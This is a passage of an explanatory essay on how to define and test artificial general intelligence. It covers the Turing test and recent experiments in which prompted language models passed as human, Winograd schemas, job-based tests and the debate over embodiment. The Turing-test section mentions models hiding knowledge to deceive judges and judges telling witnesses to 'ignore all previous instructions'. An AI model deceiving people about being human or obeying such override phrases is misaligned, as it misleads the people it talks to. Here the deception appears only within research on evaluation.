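# Defining artificial general intelligence by embodiment, learning from instruction and household tasks

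## General intelligence and operational definitions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can perform, or learn to perform, a range of tasks comparable to a human's. Authors differ on how wide the range has to be and whether it includes physical tasks such as cooking and carrying. Some researchers propose calling a machine generally intelligent if it has a body, can learn varied tasks from a human teacher, and can use what it has learned to learn more.

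Suppose a family shows a robot how to load their dishwasher. Plates go at the back, wine glasses need a light grip, and the good knives stay out. The next day they tell the robot, in words, how to lay the table for guests. They don't have to explain again what a plate looks like, how to hold a wine glass or which knives are the good ones, because the robot learned that in the first lesson. Under this proposal, how neatly the robot lays the table matters less than the fact that the first lesson made the second one shorter.

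### What the term was for

The earliest known use of the phrase is in a paper about future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that could replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. The current name arose separately, around 2002. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but preferred it to "strong AI". Calling other systems "weak" seemed needlessly dismissive of a chess computer as good as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have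 minds.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess, is a good example of what the new term "AGI" excluded. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) that researchers adopted the term because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks and lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the term a pejorative. In her view, it divided researchers into those pursuing the real goal and those wasting their time, though some of the supposedly wasted work, including game-playing, later helped the whole field.

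Goertzel conceded from the start that no real system will ever be totally general, only more general than some other. Generality is also different from skill. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word), which were barely articulate but general. Lately many people conflate the two, using "AGI" to mean a machine that surpasses us.

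### What an operational definition has to fix

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced the arrival of AGI twice in 2026. He first did so in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, contrasted this claim with recent research papers that reached the opposite conclusion. Huang made the second announcement in September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said that month that he personally thought "we're there". Neither September statement included a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, so it is hard to know what would have shown either man to be wrong.

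An operational definition replaces an abstract property with an observable performance and sets the conditions under which that performance counts. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 survey by Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), repeats an abstract definition from Goertzel, in which general intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited computing resources. This definition does not specify how complex the goals and environments must be, or how limited the resources.

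Muehlhauser listed four operational definitions, in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty. The first was the Turing test, in which a program must pass for human in conversation. The second was the coffee test, in which a robot must work out how to make coffee in a house it has never seen. The third was Goertzel's robot student test, in which a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as humans do and earn its degree. The fourth was Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines must be able to do the jobs people are paid to do.

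Any such definition has to specify which tasks count, under what conditions, with how much help, and how well the machine must do. Even careful schemes leave some of this open. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with six levels, from "No AI" through "Emerging" and "Competent" up to "Superhuman", and separately distinguished narrow systems from general ones. They judged that a handful of language models already qualified as "emerging AGI". But as Scientific American noted, the proposal does not specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to measure the human skill used for comparison. Morris called the choice of tasks an active area of research.

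The help a machine receives during a test can greatly change its score. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments, a machine has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, with no instructions in words. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard setup. With an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, the same model scored 99.9%. AGI Society reports both figures, and both are correct because they are in effect results on two different tests.

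If a definition of general intelligence requires a robot to learn a household task, such as loading a dishwasher, it needs to specify how much help the robot may receive. This includes how many demonstrations the family may give, whether they may correct the robot partway through, and whether an engineer in another room may take over its arms when it gets stuck. Unless the definition rules out remote control, a company could pass the test with a robot operated by a person.

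Pass marks are easier to write down, though not always easier to justify. The Loebner Prize, a competition based on the Turing test, offered $100,000 for a program that could fool half the judges over 30 minutes of free conversation and also interpret sound and pictures. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and would take eight successes as strong evidence of generality. In ARC Prize's comparison with people, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. Anyone setting a pass mark for kitchen tasks would have to decide how many broken glasses to allow.

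### Sufficient tests and necessary tests

A test is sufficient for general intelligence if everything that passes it is generally intelligent, and necessary if everything generally intelligent would pass it. A test is therefore not sufficient if a narrow machine passes it, and not necessary if something generally intelligent fails it.

Playing chess well once looked like a sufficient test of general intelligence. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to machine ultra-intelligence. MIRI's survey quotes both, along with a caveat from Newell's group that some trick, as different from human methods as the wheel is from the leg, might play excellent chess but teach us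 little about how people think. This is roughly what happened with Deep Blue, which won by searching enormous numbers of positions and could not play cards.

Muehlhauser gives a similar example about driving. He writes that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might well have thought that a car as capable as Google's driverless one would mean AGI had arrived, because it would have to act alone, at speed, in an unpredictable environment. But Google's engineers used what he calls "cheats". By his account, they mapped almost every road, on-ramp and parking lot in the country with high precision before they built the car, which made the problem much easier than the one the 1960s scientist had in mind.

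The imaginary 1960s test did not rule out preparation. That particular shortcut would have been useless if the test had required the car to drive through a town that nobody had mapped. The coffee test rules out the same kind of preparation by sending the robot to an unfamiliar house.

All this can look like changing the standard whenever a machine meets it. Musser observes that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after every advance, including those in chess and Go. In the case of chess, the change can fairly be defended because the machine that passed the test could do nothing else, and anyone could check that.

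A longer list of tasks helps less than one might expect. Muehlhauser imagines a "Kludge AI", which a team builds by combining the best narrow programs it can find. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. Particular humans have much the same profile, except that they aren't superhuman at anything. But the Kludge AI might well be unable to apply what it learns in one domain to another, or to solve a more or less arbitrary problem in a more or less arbitrary place. Scoring separate skills can miss that entirely, whereas the two lessons in the family's kitchen are meant to test for it directly.

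Mitchell has a related complaint about giving machines the SAT or the bar exam. These exams don't distinguish a program that repeats its training data from one that can learn flexibly, so a good score doesn't predict the same things about a machine as it does about a person. ARC Prize warns that even a full score on ARC-AGI-3 should not be taken as proof of AGI.

A person can have general intelligence and still fail a test for it. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words yet still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, but they would fail a test based on conversation.

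Job exams have the same problem on a larger scale. Muehlhauser leans towards Nilsson's employment test as his working definition, and suggests making it precise by giving the machine a vocational exam for each economically important job, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence. He doubts that any single human could pass a long list of these exams. He answers that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with general intelligence could train itself much faster. That may well be right, but he is now testing the capacity to learn a job, which one sitting of exams doesn't measure.

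### Doing, learning and scope

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) arrange competing definitions of artificial general intelligence along two axes. The first runs from AI that can do tasks out of the box to AI that can learn to do them. The second is the scope of the tasks, which can be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They also consider a third axis, from observable ability to inner experience, but leave it out because it offers no test that a machine could fail.

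Most of the famous definitions are worded in terms of what a system can do. The broadest comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, by which they meant every environment a computer could in principle simulate. Morris and colleagues at DeepMind require performance at or above human level on a wide range of tasks. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, requires the ability to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

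In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They treat humans as the only existing example of general intelligence and take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed over a century of analysing test scores. OpenAI's charter uses a narrower definition, which requires only that machines outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Nilsson's employment test is similar to OpenAI's definition.

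The best-known proposal based on learning is François Chollet's. He measures intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what its makers built in, how much experience it has had and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues consider their own proposal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", similar to Chollet's. Such a system would learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and would also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They reject the word "general" because they think no intelligence, including ours, is general in any meaningful way. The definition based on a robot in the family's kitchen also emphasises learning, but its scope is modest, covering chores that people do and care about.

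Goldfeder and colleagues claim that a definition based on learning has a practical advantage. It comes with a measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks, whereas a definition based on doing needs an ever-growing set of benchmarks. A robot that learns ten new chores in an afternoon is indeed better evidence of general intelligence than one that arrives already knowing ten. But somebody still has to pick the chores, and a robot may adapt quickly to chores that resemble its training and slowly to the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues also admit that they have not yet defined which tasks count as useful, which leaves a similar gap in their definition's scope.

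### Moravec's paradox

Choosing tasks is complicated because the ones people find hard are often not the ones that are hard for machines, as the roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988. *Moravec's Paradox and self-driving cars* (Wei, 2014) quotes him as saying that computers can fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it is "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The usual explanation is evolutionary. Walking, seeing and grasping were critical to our ancestors' survival, so natural selection made us extremely good at them, and we don't notice how much computation they take. Chess was never critical to survival, so we are bad at it and assume the game itself is hard.

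In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox empirically, that it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict which problems will turn out easy or hard for AI. This seems right as a criticism of the paradox as a law. A proper test would need a sample of tasks chosen without regard to how machines do on them, rather than a few striking contrasts between chess and walking.

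How hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to what a machine needs to do it. This weaker claim still holds, and it is enough for designing tests. For example, in 2013 Muehlhauser ranked making coffee in a stranger's house below earning a degree. By 2024, exams such as the SAT and the bar had become popular benchmarks for language models, but in September 2026 *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) found that virtually all visible progress in AI was still in work that can be done inside a computer. Robots were mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos, and a video might show the one success in a hundred attempts.

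According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Hassabis's definition covers only "cognitive" tasks, and DeepMind's "emerging" level covers only nonphysical ones, so a machine could satisfy either without ever handling an object.

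## Tests based on language

If a definition of general intelligence leaves out physical tasks, a machine can take the test entirely through typed text. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), and he deliberately left out physical tasks.

### The imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game for three players. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

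Most modern versions of the Turing test are simpler. A judge chats with a person and a machine and has to pick the person. A judge who can't tell them apart will pick the machine half the time, so 50% is the usual pass mark. In his paper, Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this prediction was not part of the criterion.

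Players in Turing's imitation game typed their answers so that their voices would not give them away. Typing also drew what Turing called "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

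Almost any subject could still come up. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. The sample answer to the sum comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred, a mistake a person might make.

Turing conceded that a machine might fail the game because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but replied that it wouldn't matter if a machine did play well. His test was therefore meant to be sufficient for thinking, but not necessary.

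The Loebner Prize was at first more lenient than Turing's game. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, an account by one of its referees, the organisers limited the topic and tenor of the conversations to give the programs a chance. This removed the open range of subjects that made Turing's game hard. The top prize, however, was much stricter than Turing's game. The International Herald Tribune (2001) reported that a program that fooled the judges in text could win only a silver medal, and that it also had to sound and look like a person to win gold. Nobody ever won either medal. The gold medal restored much of what Turing had removed, as does the Total Turing Test of the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, which adds a body.

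Adding a voice makes the test harder to pass. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested 11 speech systems. Listeners judged each system human at most 38% of the time in both English and Chinese, compared with 87% for real speakers in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Turing tests of large language models

Machines now pass the Turing test in text. The most careful evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and as human witness. In each game, the judge had up to five minutes to question a person and a machine on a split screen. The researchers analysed 1,023 of these games, with a median length of eight messages.

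Some models received only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognize a weak chatbot.

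Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 online workers, who had to keep talking for 15 minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place.

| Machine | Persona prompt | Length of game | Judges took it for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
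| ELIZA | Not applicable | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | Not applicable | 15 minutes | 17% |

When GPT-4.5 had the persona prompt, judges picked it as the human over the real person in almost three games out of four. Without the prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama passed reliably. Online workers did no better than chance at telling these versions from people, but undergraduates usually identified the human, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus lunch spots or the latest slang.

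Jones and Bergen argue that the prompt doesn't invalidate the result, since every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind. However, Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

A later experiment weakens this reservation. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish and asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt. The prompt described an ordinary young Finn who leaves sentences incomplete, forgets details and avoids textbook structure. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The researchers had publicly registered a prediction that judges would spot the machine, because they expected models to have seen far less Finnish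 than English. But with so few verdicts, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to do so. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, which hid one possible clue.

Wellyanto and colleagues made the game harder by asking whether a machine could imitate one particular person. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and tested it on that researcher's friends and colleagues. These judges chose the system over a human friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20, but neither result differs reliably from chance.

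Two further experiments used group conversations. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real group discussions from generated ones and were right 61% of the time. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues put 17 people and 19 language models into three-minute chats, four to a room, and had all of them act as judges. People still sometimes mistook the models for humans.

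### What a pass measures

Few judges question witnesses the way Turing's imaginary interrogator did. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61% of conversations included small talk and only about 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. A witness's lack of knowledge was one of the more reliable grounds for a correct verdict, so a machine now has to hide some of what it knows to pass. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few tried either.

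Judges sometimes rely on misleading clues. In the Finnish test, they cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 verdicts, and only two of those verdicts were right. Segersven and Henttonen explain that the judges didn't expect a machine to write casual Finnish so well.

A machine can therefore pass either because its text matches human text or because the judge misses a difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by using both people and models as judges. More than 3,800 people compared pairs of written answers to questions about short stories involving deception or misunderstanding. In each pair, a person wrote one answer and GPT-4 or GPT-5 wrote the other.

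People found GPT-5 harder to spot than GPT-4. On a scale where zero means guessing, they scored 0.77 at finding GPT-5's answer and 0.27 at finding the human's. GPT-5 itself scored about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors distinguished the two kinds of answer with 92.5% accuracy, so people missed much of the difference in the text. The test used single answers rather than conversations, so the result may not fully apply to a live game.

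GPT-4.5's score of 73% also supports this. Reversing every verdict in those games would have identified the machine 73% of the time, so the judges were detecting a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a person, which makes it more a test of humanlikeness than of intelligence.

AI researchers had criticized the Turing test long before any machine passed it. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues reported on a 2008 workshop about how to evaluate such systems. They called the test informal, imprecise and not designed for easy replication. They also repeated Paul Cohen's 2005 complaint that it offers no series of smaller challenges to advance research. A team whose program fails learns little about what to fix. Laird and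 colleagues wanted machines with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but saw no need for them to copy human reaction times or errors.

Recent experiments address some criticisms of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen registered their predictions in advance, repeated the test on a second population and reported percentages, which are more informative than a pass or fail. But a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a more intelligent model. GPT-4.5 went from being judged human 36% of the time to 73% because the researchers told it to act like a shy young person who uses slang. The model itself hadn't changed, so the complaint that the test rewards imitation still seems right.

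### Winograd schemas and remote work

A test can avoid rewarding imitation by asking questions that have right answers. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses pairs of nearly identical sentences containing an ambiguous pronoun. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader has to know that an object must be smaller than its container. Charm and slang don't improve the score, and guessing gets only half the answers right.

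The challenge lasted about eight years. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) gives the scores on the original 285 examples. The first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018, and a language model scored 90.1% in 2019, about as well as a person. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the successful systems were trained on large amounts of text and then on problems of the same kind.

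That extra training, like Google's mapping for its driverless car, was a kind of preparation that the test didn't exclude. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* concludes that the challenge, like the Turing test, had weaknesses that a system could exploit without human-level intelligence. Text may instead contain more information about trophies and suitcases than anyone expected. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

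In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) objects to all fixed sets of questions because developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. He prefers to let the judge ask anything, as in Turing's test, but wants to drop the deception. He notes that in the Loebner contest, a program had to fake human typing errors to fool the judges.

In Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", a judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional. The candidate gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-calling software. The judge might, for example, train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with ongoing feedback. The machine doesn't know in advance what the work will be, and it passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

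This test goes a little beyond language, because the candidate also has to operate software. It is also closer than the Turing test to the example of the family teaching a robot in their kitchen, because the machine has to learn the job from somebody. But Ng describes a pass on one job and doesn't say how many different jobs a machine would need to learn. A system built for call centres could pass if the judge happened to choose call-centre work. The test also doesn't measure whether the second job takes less teaching than the first, although a judge could easily add that.

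### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature, don't rely on any single test. The four authors, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and machine learning, answer yes to the question in their title. Erika Johnson summarises their argument for the University of California, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of its main steps. It runs roughly as follows:

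1. Humans have general intelligence. (Some people think that nobody does, but the article sets that view aside.)
2. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and real depth within them. It doesn't need perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of working or superhuman ability.
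3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. We should treat machines the same way.
4. Language models already provide more evidence of this kind than we ask of individual people.

The conclusion is that language models have general intelligence too. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. The claim is that intelligence explains the behaviour better than anything else does, which falls short of proof.

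The evidence for the fourth premise comes in three tiers. The "Turing-test level" requires a system to read, write and hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues don't require the third tier, because hardly any humans reach it. They judged in February 2026 that the leading models had reached the first two.

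In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) rejects the third premise. He argues that we infer intelligence in other people because we have no other explanation of what they do, but that we do have one for a language model, since engineers built it to predict the next piece of text. To show that a machine was intelligent, he argues, we would need evidence that this mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

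No machine could meet that condition, because everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained every human action in terms of neurons, the same reasoning would imply that nobody had ever been intelligent, which we would hardly accept. Saying that a model predicts the next piece of text also explains little about how it solves an unfamiliar problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the article, admits in Johnson's account that researchers don't understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

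In a discussion on Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, Tim Maudlin makes two objections. The first is that an enormous look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could do any typed task without being intelligent at all. He accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but thinks the conceptual point still holds. It does hold against defining intelligence as behaviour, but it is weaker against inferring intelligence from behaviour, since nobody will ever encounter such a table. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is in dispute.

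His second objection is better. An inference to the best explanation should use all the evidence, including where the system came from. A quick look is usually enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that many people have been trying hard to make imitation fruit. Language models learn from human writing, so writing like a human is weaker evidence of intelligence in them than it would be in an alien. This matters less when a model solves a problem whose answer wasn't in its training data, so the expert tier should carry more weight than any number of Turing tests.

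Elisa Freschi's reply, also on Daily Nous, is about learning. Children learn concepts from few examples, whereas language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took one year. Freschi thinks this overlooks how large the disparity is, and suggests that a baby recognises a pattern while a model relies on the quantity of data.

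The chess comparison works if general intelligence means being able to do many things. Chollet defines it as learning new things efficiently, and by that definition the comparison fails, because the player who took one year has shown more intelligence. The dispute is therefore more about the second premise than about what the models can do.

That premise has other critics. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to require a body. Will Conner thinks a generally intelligent system must also form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. The blog post *Turing cycles* objects to the question itself. Its author considers human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities,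 so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. This reply seems the fairest, and it is a good reason to say which abilities a test covers.

### What a typed test leaves out

A typed test can cover many subjects. A judge can ask about poetry and then chess, invent a problem that nobody has published, or explain the rules of a new game and see whether the machine follows them. If the machine does well for long enough on enough subjects, it has shown broad knowledge and reasoning.

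An ordinary conversation doesn't reveal how the machine acquired an ability. The machine may describe well how to load a dishwasher, but the description will be the same whether it learned from one lesson or from a million web pages. To find out, the judge would have to teach it something new, count the lessons and come back later with a related task. Later in the same paper, Turing proposed building a child machine and educating it, but his game doesn't measure how well a machine learns.

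The judge also can't see the machine do anything physical. Turing let the witnesses boast about their strength or heroism as much as they liked, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". The test therefore doesn't show whether a machine that can explain how to hold a wine glass can also pick one up.

Asking about physical experience doesn't solve this. When judges in Segersven and Henttonen's experiment looked for signs that a witness had senses and a physical setting, they did no better than chance, although there were only 14 such verdicts. Jones and Bergen found questions about human experiences among the least effective, and suggest that models can easily imitate the answers because their training data is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and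 the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. But the judges were still assessing talk about climbing, and many good climbers would probably describe their fear badly. If general intelligence includes physical skill, a typed test can't detect that skill. Chen and colleagues think motor abilities are separate from general intelligence.

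## Whether general intelligence needs a body

Many people disagree with Chen and colleagues that motor abilities are separate from general intelligence, but they don't all disagree about the same thing. They make three claims, often all at once:

- A machine needs a body to become generally intelligent.
- Physical ability is part of what general intelligence is.
- Physical action is the most convincing evidence of general intelligence.

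Any one of these claims could be true without the others. Suppose a robot learns everything it knows over years in a family's kitchen, and then its makers move its program to a computer with no camera or arms. The program may have needed a body to learn, but we could still call it intelligent without one. Another program might learn everything from text and be just as intelligent, but few people might believe it was until it had done a physical task such as cooking a meal.

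Researchers generally count a system as embodied if it can act on its surroundings and perceive the results through sensors, even if it has no arms or legs.

### Learning what words mean

The best-known argument that a machine needs a body to become intelligent starts from a thought experiment about a dictionary. In 1990 Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese words, so the learner would never find out what any of them refers to. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad meant the example to illustrate the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by rules. The symbols meant something only to the people who read them, and *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) compares them to the symbols in a book.

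This is the symbol grounding problem. Harnad's solution is that some words must get their meaning from direct contact with the things they refer to, and other words can then be defined using these. A child can learn the word "zebra" from a description, but only because the child has already seen horses and stripes. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) exempts words such as "if" from this requirement because they have a grammatical use but don't refer to anything. Such words make up at most 5% of the vocabulary.

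Harnad concluded that a typed test isn't enough. To pass his Total Turing Test, a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in both what it says and what it does with objects, and its words have to match its actions. A machine that talks about cats must also be able to pick out a cat and behave towards it as people do. The machine therefore "has to be a robot", as *Codes, communication and cognition* (2019) puts it.

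Harnad draws another reason for preferring robots from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined answering questions in Chinese by following a conversation program's rules by hand, without understanding the language. If the program is only a set of rules for symbols, a person who follows them does everything the computer does. Harnad points out that a person can't do everything a robot does this way, because seeing a cat, for example, requires light to fall on a sensor. He admits that a robot could pass his test without our knowing how or why it felt anything, if it did.

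*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls Harnad's problem ill-posed because it assumes the older view of intelligence as a system of designed symbols, which then need attaching to the world. A robot that develops its own words from what it senses would never face the problem. *DREAMT* (2019) cites experiments from 1999 in which Luc Steels's robots developed a basic language in this way. This criticism applies to how Harnad framed the question, and it doesn't support the view that intelligence can do without a body.

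Language models are a more serious problem for Harnad. *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices* (2008) called it unlikely that any machine with only linguistic abilities could pass even the typed Turing test, for the same reason that nobody can learn every word from a dictionary. Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model, has since passed in Jones and Bergen's experiment with the help of a persona prompt. Harnad admits that ChatGPT's abilities surprised him, but he still denies that it understands anything. He suspects that language at this scale contains regularities that partly make up for its lack of contact with the world.

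He may be right about understanding, but the grounding argument's most easily tested prediction has failed. The argument does establish that words have to connect to the world somewhere, but not that each machine has to make the connection for itself.

### Building up from perception and action

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to a similar view through engineering. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that AI researchers were wrong to start by giving a program a description of the world to reason about, leaving seeing and moving for later. Brooks instead built robots in layers, each of which connected sensing directly to action. The lowest layer might make the robot avoid obstacles, and the next might make it wander. Each layer had to work in the real world before he added another. Such a robot keeps little or no internal map because it can always sense its surroundings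 again.

One of these robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part of the program that moved the arm reached out when it detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the part that drove the wheels. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a beam of light between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that somebody handed to it, although its program contained no plan for that.

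Brooks supported his approach with an argument from evolution. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that were good at moving and sensing than it then took to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once the ability to get around and react is in place.

This prediction has not come true, though it was reasonable in 1990. Robots like Herbert never developed into machines that could converse, and language models learned to converse and do mathematics without first acquiring the abilities of insects. Abilities can evidently be developed in a different order from the one evolution followed. Brooks's supporters can fairly reply that language models learned from text written by humans, who did evolve through those stages. Nobody has yet built a generally capable machine without drawing on what humans have produced.

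In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) give a more recent version of the case, which came out of an August 2025 workshop. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for creating generally intelligent agents. In their account, an embodied system acts autonomously, senses and changes its environment, and keeps an identity over time. It can be physical, biological or simulated. By exploring, it gets the experience it needs to understand its environment, along with rewards and punishments that mean something to it.

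Proponents of embodiment give two main reasons for thinking that general intelligence needs a body. First, the only agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. Second, if intelligence is adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce, then many animals have it too, and there is a clear evolutionary line from them to us.

Neither reason is very strong. Every agreed example of an intelligent agent also has a metabolism, but few people conclude that a machine needs one to be intelligent. A definition that mentions surviving and reproducing already implies a body, so it can't be evidence that intelligence depends on one. Fellous and colleagues allow that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence and suggest that embodiment may be the key to "actual" general intelligence, but it is hard to see what observation would distinguish the two.

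Still, a hypothesis can be worth pursuing before anyone has good evidence for it, and some governments are pursuing this one. *China's Embodied AI*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, describes a nationwide move in China, supported by policy, towards AI that learns through the interaction of body, brain and environment. Many scientists and companies in the United States and Europe instead regard language models as the most promising route to general intelligence.

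### Thinking without senses

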